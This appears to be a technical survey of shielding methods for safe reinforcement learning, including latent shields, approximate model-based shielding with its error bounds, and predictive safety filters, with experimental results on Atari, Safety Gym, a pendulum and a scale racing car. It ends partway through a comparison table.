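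A shield with a learned model cannot protect the agent from the start, because the classifier needs examples of violations. Unless the model can be trained beforehand, the agent has to visit unsafe states during training, which He and colleagues call "a necessary sacrifice." In the fixed grid, the agent committed 1,262 violations with the learned shield and none with the shield that had the exact simulator and a ready-made test for unsafe states. Such violations are acceptable in a game but not for a robot that could break in its first fall.

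An effective shield also leaves its classifier fewer new violations to learn from, which is a difficulty for any shield that keeps learning. In a single demonstration, He et al. gave three trained agents the same starting image and the same sequence of ten actions, then decoded each model's predictions into pictures. The latent-shielded agent's model produced the most accurate pictures. He et al. suggest that the agent with the exact simulator did worse partly because it had never entered an unsafe state, so its model had trouble representing one.

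The classifier can also miss hazards that differ from the past violations it learned from. If the grid later contained a dangerous square of a different colour, the classifier might label it safe. Hafner and colleagues list overconfidence outside the training data among the main difficulties of planning with learned models. A shield with this problem could classify all 20 rollouts as safe and raise no alarm.

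### When to switch the shield on

An untrained shield can also block the exploration that would improve it. He et al. describe a classifier that happens to label every state unsafe at first. Under their algorithm, the shield would veto every proposal, find no alternative and make the agent act at random. Every step would also earn the same penalty, so the policy would have nothing useful to learn from. Smaller errors could last longer. If the classifier wrongly labels one corridor unsafe, the shield keeps the agent out, so the agent rarely gathers the evidence that would correct the label.

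Their solution is a shield introduction schedule, which leaves the shield off until the classifier's error stops falling quickly. In the grid world, the shield was off for the first 10 episodes, on every third episode until episode 20, on every second episode until episode 30, and always on after that. The threshold also fell gradually from 0.5 to 0.125 during training, so the shield needed less evidence to veto an action as the model improved. On the cliff road, the shield came on after 60 episodes, 50 of which used random actions to collect initial data.

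To test the schedule, He and colleagues trained five agents with it and five without it in the fixed grid. The agents with the schedule consistently earned more reward over the first 100 episodes. The published comparison covers only reward, not how many extra violations the unshielded episodes caused.

Brorholt and colleagues found the same problem in a different kind of learned shield. They assumed the possible transitions were known and estimated only their probabilities, recomputing the shield as the agent collected data. Their cautious shields, based on Galesloot and colleagues' method, treat an unfamiliar action much like a known dangerous one. In a simulated aircraft collision-avoidance task, cautious shields did not produce the safest policies. The agent found an acceptable route early, and the shield then kept it on that route even though a safer one might have existed.

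Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield for a random 5% of its actions instead of delaying the shield. In two of their five environments, agents without this exemption missed better routes. The exemption is also risky, because nothing protects the agent during those actions. The best interval between shield updates also varied. In a grid with a predator, final policies were unsafe in 9.7% of episodes when the shield was updated every 250 training episodes, and in 3.7% when it was updated every 1,500. In a grid with sinkholes, updates every 500 episodes produced the most reward.

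A shield that is too permissive at first causes a different problem. Goodall and Belardinelli explain in *RECREG* that if early errors let through unsafe actions with high rewards, the policy may keep proposing them after the shield has learned to block them. He et al.'s penalty for vetoes discourages this. A later version of latent shielding, in Goodall and Belardinelli's *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), dropped both the penalty and the schedule. *RECREG* addresses the problem again by giving every rejected action a value of zero during learning, in a setting where rewards are never negative.

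### What a veto leaves for inspection

He and colleagues argue that a latent shield is easier to explain than a safety critic because an engineer can decode the imagined trajectories that led to a veto into images. An image of the agent on a red square two steps later shows what the shield predicted and when. If an image shows the agent passing through a wall, the engineer knows that the model has misjudged how the agent moves.

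The pictures are only indirect evidence of why the shield intervened, though. The classifier takes the latent state as input, and a separate network generates the image, so the label and the image can conflict. A trajectory may look harmless even though the classifier labelled it unsafe, and the engineer can't tell from the picture alone which network is wrong. The engineer should also see the safe rollouts. If the shield vetoed an action because 4 of 20 rollouts were unsafe, showing only those four would make the violation look certain.

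A predicted trajectory can look convincing and still be a false alarm. When the shield blocks an action, nobody sees whether the predicted violation would have happened. In a simulator, researchers can replay the blocked action from the same state and count how often the violation occurs. On a physical robot, they can compare the model's predictions with the outcomes of actions the shield allowed, but those are mostly actions the model predicted to be safe.

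The trajectory also does not explain why the agent proposed the action. An ordinary world model can show what a different action would have led to, but not what would have made the agent choose it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second model on reversed recordings. It generates an image of the earlier state in which the agent would have preferred the other action.

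Singh and colleagues tested these images with 70 people, who had to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. In each of four scenarios, someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. All participants saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw the generated images. Singh and colleagues report that those 37 understood the agent's policy significantly better. The other 33 saw no predicted futures, so the study does not measure how much a shield's imagined trajectories would have helped on their own.

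## Approximate model-based shielding: longer lookahead and its error bounds

The latent shields in the previous experiments looked at most six steps ahead. Looking further would give earlier warnings but also let more of the learned model's errors accumulate. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended latent shielding to 30 steps in Atari games. Their method, AMBS, simulates the first 15 steps and relies on safety critics for the rest. They also calculated how accurate the world model has to be for the shield's risk estimates to hold.

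### Two policies and a count of failed rollouts

AMBS uses the world model of DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer with the same kind of recurrent state-space model. As with latent shielding, the engineer only has to label violations. The system uses these labels and the agent's experience to train two policies. The task policy learns only to maximise reward, and the backup policy learns only to minimise expected future cost, where a violation has a cost of *C* = 10 and every other state has a cost of 0. Both policies learn from simulated experience, so the violations they commit during this training happen only in the model. An engineer who already has a good backup policy, such as braking a car, can use that instead.

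AMBS replaces latent shielding's violation classifier with a network that predicts the cost of each latent state. The predicted cost can be any number, so the model can spread its uncertainty over several steps. If an enemy will hit the player at step 7 or step 8, the model can predict a cost of about 5 for each step, and the total is still about 10. A classifier that labels a state unsafe only when the probability of a violation exceeds 50% could label both steps safe.

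When the task policy proposes an action, the shield works as follows:

1. As in latent shielding, it simulates *m* rollouts of *H* steps, each beginning with the proposed action and continuing with the task policy's choices.
2. It adds up the predicted costs in each rollout, discounting later ones slightly, and adds a critic's estimate of the costs that would follow.
3. A rollout fails if its total reaches the discounted cost of a single violation at step *T*.
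4. If the share of rollouts that pass is at least 1 − Δ + ε, the agent executes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses.

Here Δ is the highest acceptable probability of a violation within *T* steps, and ε is a margin for errors in the estimate (earlier shields used ε for the limit itself). As long as the estimate is within ε of the truth, every action the shield allows meets the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli also considered a threshold of 1 − Δ − ε in their earlier Atari paper. That shield would never block an acceptable action, but it would allow some unacceptable ones.

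The shield simulates only the task policy, so it vetoes some actions that it could have corrected at a later step. After a veto, the agent executes the backup policy's action, which the shield has not simulated and which may be no better than the rejected one, especially early in training.

### What the critics add

Goodall and Belardinelli use the example of a robot in a grid to show why critics are needed. The grid contains vats of acid and a conveyor belt that leads into one of them. A robot that steps onto the belt cannot get off, so being on the belt is an unrecoverable state. A shield that checks two squares ahead does not detect the acid from the start of the belt, so it lets the robot step on.

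A safety critic estimates the total discounted cost that the task policy will incur from a given state onwards, so it can learn that the belt is dangerous. As the robot repeatedly ends up in the acid, in reality or simulation, the estimate rises first for the squares next to the vat and then for squares further back. The shield then needs to simulate only the step onto the belt, because the estimate accounts for the rest of the ride.

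Overestimated costs would cause false alarms, so AMBS trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. It also treats a violation as the end of the episode, which keeps the estimate from exceeding 10. Without this cap, two violations well beyond step *T* could add up to enough cost to fail a rollout.

Taking the lower of two estimates may make the shield too permissive. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) trained a group of cost critics for a related method and compared three ways of combining their estimates into training targets. The average worked best. The minimum underestimated costs and led to dangerous violations, while the maximum overestimated them and led to worse solutions. Their method differs from AMBS in several ways, but the result suggests that AMBS misses some violations in exchange for fewer false alarms.

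The pass threshold creates a more basic limitation. With a discount factor of 0.997 and *T* = 30, a rollout fails when its total reaches 10 × 0.997²⁹, or about 9.17. If the simulated part of the rollout has no costs, the rollout fails only if the critic's estimate alone reaches 9.17. A violation that was certain to happen soon after the rollout ends would produce an estimate that high, but a 50% chance of one would produce an estimate of about 5, and the rollout would pass.

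Suppose all the rollouts for an action end in states from which the task policy has a 50% chance of a violation within the next 15 steps. If the shield simulated those steps, about half the rollouts would fail and it would veto the action, but with the critic every rollout passes. The critic therefore extends the lookahead for unrecoverable states such as the conveyor belt, where a violation is almost certain, but it misses most ordinary risks beyond step 15.

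A larger *T* would not solve this cleanly, because the critic's single number combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would come. With *T* = 100, the threshold would drop to about 7.4, so a rollout would fail if a violation were certain 100 steps away, but also if there were a 75% chance of an immediate one.

Latyshev and colleagues tested a planner that simulates only three steps ahead, both with and without a critic. The Atari experiments do not make this comparison for AMBS. Without a critic, the planner detected some hazards too late, and keeping it safe required such strict cost limits that the agent earned much less reward. With a critic, the early cost estimates were so high that the agent barely explored, and its performance improved only after the estimates fell below the limit. A critic can lengthen the warning but delay learning, because the policy it evaluates at first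 really is unsafe.

### How many rollouts the estimate needs

Even with an exact model, the share of failed rollouts varies by chance. Goodall and Belardinelli use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to be from the true average. To get within ε of the true probability, except with a chance of at most δ, the shield needs

*m* ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

rollouts. With a learned model, ε has to cover model error as well. If half of it is reserved for that purpose, the sampling error must stay within ε/2, and the shield needs four times as many rollouts:

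*m* ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

The published settings are Δ = 0.1, ε = 0.09 and *m* = 512. The required share is 1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99, so an action passes only if at most 5 of the 512 rollouts fail. The permissive threshold would allow up to 97 failures.

With an exact model, 512 rollouts would give at least 99.95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.09 of the truth. With a learned model, the second formula gives only about 75%. The paper lists 99% confidence among its settings, citing a similar bound that counts only overestimates of safety, but the one-sided version of the second formula gives about 87%. Reaching 99% with the formula as stated would take 1,309 rollouts.

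Sampling is a smaller problem than the 75% figure suggests. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible probability, but the shield only has to avoid passing actions that are too risky. If the model is exact and an action leads to a violation 10% of the time, about 51 of the 512 rollouts should fail, and the chance that 5 or fewer do is negligible.

The strict threshold instead causes false alarms. Even with an exact model, the shield would veto an action with a 1% risk about 40% of the time and one with a 2% risk about 94% of the time, though both are far below the nominal 10% limit. In effect, the shield enforces a limit of roughly 1% unless the model underestimates the risk.

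### How model error adds up

More rollouts reduce the sampling error but do nothing about the model's own mistakes. To limit these, Goodall and Belardinelli use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any event. Suppose that for every state this distance is at most α for the next step. The effect on a longer prediction then follows in four steps:

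1. A real step and a simulated step from the same state can be matched up so that they lead to different states with a probability of at most α.
2. If the real and simulated paths have agreed so far, the next step again starts from the same state, so the chance that they separate there is also at most α.
3. Over *n* steps, the chance that they separate at any point is at most *n*α.
4. Paths that never separate either both contain a violation or both avoid one. The model's risk estimate is therefore wrong by at most *n*α.

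To keep this error below ε over *n* steps, the error per step has to be less than ε/*n*. With ε = 0.09 and 30 steps, that means less than 0.003. Doubling the horizon would halve the allowed error per step.

This limit is the condition in the 2023 paper, but it is too loose for the 75% guarantee. According to the published proof, a per-step error of ε/*n* changes the risk estimate by at most ε/2, which leaves the other ε/2 of the allowed error for sampling. But the four steps above give a bound of ε, which leaves no room for sampling error.

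Suppose, for example, that an action brings a violation risk of 0.36% at each of the next 30 steps, or about 10.3% in total. If the model underestimates the risk by 0.3 percentage points per step, it predicts a total of only 1.8%. The shield should veto this action but would allow it about one time in ten. With half that error, the model would predict about 6.1%, and the shield would almost never allow the action.

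A later paper, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024), states the condition in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence must be at most ε²/(2*n*²), which is 0.0000045 at these settings. Pinsker's inequality, which relates the two measures, converts this into the per-step error that the 75% figure requires, at most ε/(2*n*), or 0.0015.

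### Whether a learned model can be that accurate

For an environment with few states, Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how much data would guarantee a given accuracy. Suppose each action in a grid world can lead to one of four neighbouring squares. Their formula requires about 14 million uses of every likely action in every state to guarantee a per-step error of at most 0.003 with 99% confidence. Halving the error to 0.0015 would require four times as many. The formula covers the worst case, so a real model might reach this accuracy with far less data, but confirming that would require measuring the model's error.

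Goodall and Belardinelli did not measure the per-step error in their Atari experiments. They argue that DreamerV3's training tends to reduce this error, because it reduces the difference between the latent states computed with and without the current image. They prove that this difference is an upper limit on the error in predicting the real state, provided the latent state retains everything relevant from past observations. But the proof does not show how small the difference becomes, and they express only "the hope" that their bounds apply.

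The condition also applies to every state, including those the agent has rarely visited. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that accuracy may be necessary only in states relevant to safety. That would help if most errors occurred elsewhere, but dangerous states are often rarely visited, especially once a shield keeps the agent away from them. The bounds also assume that the shield simulates all *T* steps. AMBS simulates 15 and uses critics to estimate safety beyond that, but the theorem does not cover the critics' errors.

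Even if all the conditions held, Δ = 0.1 would be a weak guarantee for a long game. Each decision in these experiments lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so 30 steps are about two seconds of play. An agent with exactly a 10% risk of a violation in every two-second period would have about a 96% chance of at least one within a minute.

### Results on five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on five games for 10 million interactions each, using the same settings for every game. The emulator randomly repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time, unlike in the tests of the bounded-prescience shield. The comparison included DreamerV3 without a shield, DreamerV3 with an adaptive penalty for expected violations, and two agents that learn without a world model, IQN and Rainbow.

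The safety rules varied by game. In Assault, the player must not get hit or overheat the gun. In the basketball game Double Dunk, the player must stay in bounds and clear the ball before shooting. In Enduro, the player must not crash the car, and in Kung-Fu Master, the player must not lose energy or a life. In Seaquest, the submarine must not get hit or run out of oxygen, and it may surface only with a rescued diver on board.

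The table gives the total number of violations during training.

| Game | DreamerV3, no shield | DreamerV3 with AMBS | DreamerV3 with penalty | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 188,363 | did not converge |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
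| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

The shielded agent had fewer violations than the unshielded DreamerV3 agent in every game. Violations fell by 97% in Kung-Fu Master and 92% in Double Dunk, but only 33% in Assault and 21% in Enduro. In Enduro, both agents without a world model had fewer violations than the shielded agent, even though neither had any protection. Goodall and Belardinelli could not explain this, but suggest DreamerV3 may be less suited to the game.

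Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller reductions could be due to chance. Changing the learning algorithm also had a large effect by itself. In Double Dunk, the unshielded IQN agent committed about a fifth as many violations as the unshielded DreamerV3 agent. The reductions in Kung-Fu Master and Double Dunk are still large enough to be convincing.

Averaged over training, agents shielded with AMBS still committed about one violation a minute in Kung-Fu Master and one every five seconds in Enduro. These averages include early training, when the world model, the critics and the backup policy had learned little. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the method offers few guarantees during that period and suggest starting from recorded or expert data.

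The shield did not reduce the agents' best scores. In Seaquest the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550, in Assault it tripled, and in Enduro and Double Dunk it barely changed. These scores are each from a single episode, so they do not show how the agents usually performed. The paper attributes the improvements to a link between safe play and high scores in these games.

The experiments also don't show how early the alarms came. The paper counts violations but not vetoes, so we can't tell how many vetoes were false alarms or how many came too late for the backup policy to help. The shield can warn at most about two seconds before harm, and it simulates only the first of those seconds. This lookahead of 30 steps, or 120 frames, is much longer than the five-step search of the bounded-prescience shield, but still too short to catch a bad throw in Bowling, where the miss comes hundreds of frames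 later.

The longer lookahead takes a lot of computation. For every action, AMBS predicts up to 512 × 15 = 7,680 steps, compared with at most 120 for a single check by the latent shield on the cliff road. The rollouts are independent, so a graphics processor can compute many of them in parallel.

### When safety and reward conflict

In their 2024 paper, Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks. The agent sees a camera image and controls a vehicle with two continuous inputs. It earns a point for each goal it reaches and must avoid hazardous areas, which often lie on the shortest route. The most rewarding behaviour is therefore unsafe, which was not the case in the Atari games.

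The original shield worked poorly here, and the agents' rewards varied widely. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the task policy and the backup policy were competing for control. The task policy steers through a hazard towards the goal, the shield rejects the action, and the backup policy brakes. At the next step, the task policy proposes the same action again. Because it has no information about safety, it never learns to drive around the hazard, and the vehicle may make no progress.

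Their remedy was to give the task policy information about costs during training. They tried three versions:

- The simplest subtracts a critic's estimate of future costs from the reward the policy learns from.
- A second version also gives less credit for reward earned through an action that is riskier than the alternatives in the same state.
- The third looks for simulated trajectories that break the constraint and reduces the credit for reward earned in them.

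They trained five agents of each type on three tasks and compared them with DreamerV3 agents that had the adaptive penalty but no shield. The results below are averages. "Reward" is the total per episode at the end of training.

| Task | Violations, AMBS with simple penalty | Violations, penalty only | Reward, AMBS with simple penalty | Reward, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
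| PointGoal2 | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

AMBS cut violations by 43% to 63%, consistently across all three versions. This is stronger evidence than the Atari results because it comes from several runs and a comparison agent that also learned to avoid costs. The shielded agents learned more slowly, though, and earned less reward in every task. The version with the simple penalty had slightly fewer violations than the other two but was less stable over time. When training on PointGoal1 continued to 10 million frames, its performance appeared to deteriorate, while the other two versions ended with rewards close to those of the unshielded agents.

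The results do not show that the error bounds held. The 2024 paper kept the same values of *H*, *T*, *m*, Δ and ε and again did not report the model's per-step error. It notes that earlier research has established how much data is enough to meet the condition for some simpler continuous systems, such as those with linear dynamics, but camera images of a driving course are not among them.

### Using the model less often

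Errors in the world model also matter less if the agent does not depend on simulation at every step. *SafeDreamer* (2023), another method built on DreamerV3, includes a version that trains a safe policy in the world model and then lets this policy act directly. The policy balances reward against cost using a weight that adjusts during training. The agent decides faster because it does not plan before acting, but nothing checks its individual actions, so if the policy has learned an unsafe habit, no simulated violation will trigger an alarm.

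SPOWL, the method of Latyshev and colleagues, combines direct action with planning. It trains a safe policy and a world model that predicts rewards and costs without reconstructing images. At each step it does the following:

1. It simulates several three-step action sequences chosen by the safe policy and calculates their average predicted reward and cost.
2. It searches for sequences whose predicted reward is at least as high as this average and whose predicted cost is no higher. Critics supply the estimates for everything after the third step.
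3. It compares the first action of the resulting plan with the safe policy's own action. The agent follows the plan only if the critics rate its action at least as good on both reward and cost. Otherwise it follows the policy.

Latyshev and colleagues made the cost limit in the second step change as the policy improves, because fixed limits either stopped the agent from exploring or allowed too many violations. The agents took more than 60% of their actions from plans. Planning helped most when the agent had to push objects, but the policy alone did better early in training with a four-legged robot whose movements were hard to model.

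SPOWL was compared with other methods on seven tasks, using sensor readings instead of images. On PointGoal1, after 5 million steps, SPOWL earned a reward of 26.9 per episode with a cost of 1.5. TD-MPC2, the planner SPOWL's world model is based on, earned 27.5 with a cost of 52.3 because it ignored safety. SafeDreamer had a lower final cost than SPOWL in five of the seven tasks but always earned less reward, and in some tasks it hardly learned at all. The comparison may be unfair to SafeDreamer, whose strongest results came from images. In one task SafeDreamer could not collect data because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps.

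Latyshev and colleagues describe the switch as a way to reduce the effect of an inaccurate world model, but the switch does not measure the model's accuracy. The critics that choose between the plan and the policy use the same latent state as the planner and are trained alongside it. If the model represents a dangerous situation as harmless, as can happen in situations unlike its training data, the plan and the critics' ratings may both be wrong in the same way. A direct test would compare the model's predictions with what happens next, or train several models and check whether their predictions differ.

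SPOWL also has to learn from violations. On PointGoal1, its average cost during training was 0.0133 per step, or about 66,500 over 5 million steps, though the trained agent's cost was only 1.5 per episode. Latyshev and colleagues say these early violations are the main obstacle to using SPOWL where safety constraints must hold throughout learning.

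## Predictive safety filters: a safe backup plan at every step

A predictive safety filter checks whether at least one plan could keep the system safe after the proposed action. The plan must end in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. AMBS instead simulates what the agent would do next and relies on a learned critic after the rollout. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) developed the filter in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input, plus a disturbance. They extended it to nonlinear systems in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). The bounded-prescience shield for Atari games also searched for a single safe path, but the path didn't have to end in a terminal safe set, so it could end one step before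 an unavoidable crash.

### A car that must be able to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20/5 = 4 seconds and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Ten times a second, a shield checks the agent's action by simulating 15 steps at constant speed, which covers 30 metres.

If a broken-down lorry blocks the road, this shield raises the alarm only when the lorry is 30 metres away. The car then brakes as hard as it can but still hits the lorry at 10 m/s. The alarm comes 1.5 seconds before the car would reach the lorry at constant speed, but half a second too late for braking to prevent the collision.

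Simulating 21 steps, or 42 metres, would solve the problem at this speed. At 30 m/s, however, the car needs 90 metres to stop, so the rollout would have to be 31 steps long. An engineer who chooses a fixed horizon has to know the worst case in advance.

A predictive safety filter lets the car hold its speed for another step only if it could still stop in time afterwards. At 20 m/s, the plan is one step at constant speed, which covers 2 metres, then 40 steps of braking, which cover another 40 metres. The filter intervenes when the lorry is less than 42 metres away. It needs no information about the road beyond that point, because the car would already have stopped. This assumes that standing still is safe, which may not be true on a motorway.

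With too short a horizon, this filter makes the car unnecessarily slow, whereas the short rollout misses a collision. If the filter could plan only 15 steps, it would hold the car to about 7 m/s, because at higher speeds the car could not keep its speed for one step and then stop within the remaining 14.

### The optimisation problem

The filter is based on model predictive control, in which a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, applies the first input and then plans again from the new state. An ordinary predictive controller chooses the plan that performs the task best. The filter leaves the task to the agent and chooses the plan whose first input is closest to the agent's proposal. At every step, it solves this problem:

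minimise ‖*u*₀ − *u*ₚ‖

Here *u*ₚ is the proposed input and *u*₀ is the first input of the plan. The plan has *N* steps and must meet four conditions:

- It starts from the current state, *x*₀.
- Each later state follows from the model, *x*ᵢ₊₁ = f(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ).
- Every state satisfies the safety constraints, and every input is physically possible.
- The final state, *x*_N, lies in the terminal safe set.

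If an acceptable plan can begin with the proposal, the minimum is zero and the filter passes the proposal on unchanged. Otherwise it applies *u*₀, the closest input that still leaves a safe plan. For example, if the car is 41 metres from the lorry and the agent proposes to hold its speed, the filter brakes at about 2.5 m/s² for that step, just enough for the car to stop in time if it brakes fully from then on.

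The filter can therefore make smaller corrections than a shield that hands control to a backup policy. It also intervenes as late as the model allows, so without a safety margin, any error in the model could make it act too late.

### Why a safe plan remains available

Suppose the filter has found an *N*-step plan and applied its first input. If the model is exact, the system is now in the state that the plan predicted, and the remaining *N* − 1 inputs still lead safely into the terminal set. If the terminal controller can keep the system in that set, the filter can append one input from that controller to get a new *N*-step plan. A safe plan therefore exists at the next step too and, by the same argument, at every later step.

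Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. For the car, the old plan was to hold its speed for one step and then brake for 40. The new plan is to brake for 40 steps and then stand still for one. The argument doesn't depend on what the agent proposes, so it holds for an untrained neural network as well as a careful driver. But it requires a safe plan at the start. If the filter starts when the car is already 35 metres from the lorry, braking cannot prevent the collision.

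The argument above needs a terminal set that the system never has to leave. Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow sets that the system may leave without breaking a constraint. One of their examples is a pendulum hanging near its lowest point, which can swing out of the terminal set for a moment without reaching a forbidden angle. The filter may then be unable to extend the old plan, so the next full-length problem may have no solution. In that case, it does the following:

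1. It solves the problem again with one step fewer. The rest of the old plan is a solution, so this shorter problem always has one.
2. If the full-length problem still has no solution at the next step, the filter shortens the plan again.
3. If the plan runs out, the system has reached the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over.

The filter returns to normal operation as soon as a full-length plan exists again. The backup plan usually just proves that the agent's action was safe, and the system carries it out only when the filter finds no better plan.

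### Margins for model error

If the model is slightly wrong, the system does not end up exactly where planned, and the rest of the plan may no longer be safe. Both versions of the filter therefore plan with stricter constraints than the real ones. For the car, this would mean planning to stop several metres before the lorry.

In the linear version, the disturbance at each step can take any value within a known bound. A feedback controller steers the real state back towards the planned one, which keeps the difference between them within a fixed region. Wabersich and Zeilinger picture this region as a tube around the plan and tighten each constraint by the tube's width, so the real state is safe anywhere inside it. The guarantee is not probabilistic, because it holds for every disturbance within the bound.

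In the nonlinear version, the margin grows along the plan because errors have more time to accumulate. With each constraint scaled so that its limit is 1, the limit at step *i* becomes 1 − ε*ᵢ*, where

ε*ᵢ* = ε(1 − (√ρ)^*i*) / (1 − √ρ)

The margin after one step is ε, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how much of a deviation remains after the controller corrects it for one step. The margin grows more slowly when the controller corrects errors better.

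Wabersich and Zeilinger used ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and *N* = 20 for a simulated pendulum, which gives a margin of about 36% at step 19 and 38% at step 20, the end of the plan. The margin reduced the pendulum's swing limit from 185 degrees to about 118 degrees at step 19. The last state had to lie in the terminal set, which the margin narrowed from 30 to about 19 degrees on either side of the hanging position. With the same settings, a plan of 58 steps would have no permitted states left at its end, so making plans longer eventually stops being useful, even with unlimited computing time.

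The size of the model's error may not be known for certain. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that the real system follows fixed rules with unknown parameters, which engineers estimate from data. They use the estimates to derive a region that contains the model's error with probability *p*_S, and they allow plans only where this region is small enough. They prove that, with probability at least *p*_S, the system then satisfies every constraint at every future step.

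This is stronger than the limit in AMBS, which applied to each two-second period separately. Here, *p*_S is the probability that the error bounds are correct, and if they are, no violation ever occurs. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the system could fail repeatedly.

The proof shows that, for any chosen margin, a small enough model error is tolerable, but it doesn't calculate how small. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest simulating the system many times with randomly chosen parameters and reducing the permitted error until no run breaks a constraint. They set the pendulum's margins by this kind of sampling, so its safety depended partly on tests rather than proof.

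In that simulation, a learning algorithm had to swing the pendulum from hanging to upright without passing 185 degrees on one side or 60 degrees on the other. It started with only a little data from around the hanging position. With the filter, it succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of practice, and never broke the constraints. The same learning policy did break them without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

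The model can also be a neural network, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026). Its filter plans through a series of sets meant to contain every state the system could reach despite model error, and again requires the plan to end in a terminal set.

### Simulating a fixed backup policy

Solving an optimisation problem at every step can be slow. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, replaced it with a single simulation. His shield works as follows:

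1. It simulates one step of the agent's learned policy.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates a fixed backup policy for up to *N* steps.
3. If the backup reaches a set of permanently safe states without a violation, the shield allows the agent's action.
4. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy's action.

The proof resembles the one for the filter. The shield allows an action only if the backup policy can bring the system to safety afterwards. If the shield rejects the action, the backup policy can still do so from the current state. For the car, the backup policy could be to brake as hard as possible.

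The drawback of this simplicity is that the shield checks only one way out. If the next lane is free, an optimiser may find a plan that steers around the lorry, but a shield whose backup only brakes still intervenes 42 metres away. The shield also switches completely between the agent and the backup. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes an intermediate method called Backup CBF, which also relies on a fixed backup policy but chooses the permitted input closest to the agent's proposal.

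Bastani tested his shield on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole. The agent and the part of the backup that brings the pole back under control had both trained on runs of 200 steps. Over 200 steps, the agent was always safe without a shield. Over 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited without the shield were safe, but all of them were safe with it. These figures come from 100 random runs.

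The agent can do very little unless the backup is good at returning the system to safety. When Bastani removed the recovery part, leaving only a controller that could balance the pole near upright, the cart stayed safe but hardly moved. The test relied on known dynamics, and Bastani used an approximation of the cart's equations to calculate the permanently safe states. He concedes that the formal guarantee does not cover such approximations.

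Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, added random disturbances with a known distribution. Their backup is a predictive controller that keeps the system within a tube around its plan. They estimate the tube's width from simulated runs, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. They tested it on the cart and on a simulated vehicle among randomly placed obstacles.

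### A racing car on a real track

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested the optimising version on a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car, driven around a track 0.80 metres wide. The filter ran 80 times a second and planned 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead. Cameras around the track measured the car's position, so the car did not have to find the track edges itself.

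Tearle and colleagues used a terminal set of states in which a simple controller could keep the car close to the centre line at constant speed, so the car did not need to be able to stop within 0.75 seconds. They calculated the set for 21 curvatures, from sharp left to sharp right bends. They then ran 1,000 searches from random starting points for a state from which the controller would leave the set, and found none.

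In the first test, a person steered with a joystick and deliberately missed corners or swerved towards the wall. The filter let safe commands through almost unchanged, corrected the dangerous ones and kept the car on the track. In the second test, a neural network learned to imitate an expert controller by driving the real car. During the first training session, it often tried to cut corners, and the filter had to intervene. A few sessions later, the filter made almost no major corrections.

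The experiment shows that the optimisation can run fast enough for a small car driven aggressively, but it is weaker evidence for the guarantee. The analysis of the terminal set covers stretches of constant curvature but not the transitions between them. Tearle and colleagues also turned the track edges and the terminal condition into soft constraints, which a plan may break for a penalty, so that the optimiser could always return an answer. They report a few recorded drives rather than a failure rate, and do not count unnecessary interventions.

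### Terminal sets and computing time

Designers have to find the terminal set before the filter can work. A standstill is an obvious choice for a car on an empty road, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. Tearle and colleagues say the main difficulty in designing their filter is constructing this set. A small set is easier to verify, but the system then needs longer plans to reach it.

Safety also depends on the surroundings. A parking space is no longer safe if another vehicle is about to drive into it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies constructing a valid terminal set while the robot is moving as the remaining challenge for such methods. A set calculated in advance for an empty room may be wrong once the robot encounters people or furniture.

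In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) compare the filter with two alternatives. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the violations to find the largest possible safe set, much as synthesis does for a finite game. A control barrier function assigns each state a number that shows whether it is safe, and the controller must choose inputs that keep this number in the safe range. Their table also includes model predictive shielding, which they describe as a simulation-based variant of the predictive filter.

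| Method | What engineers prepare in advance | What the system computes at each step |
|---|---|---|
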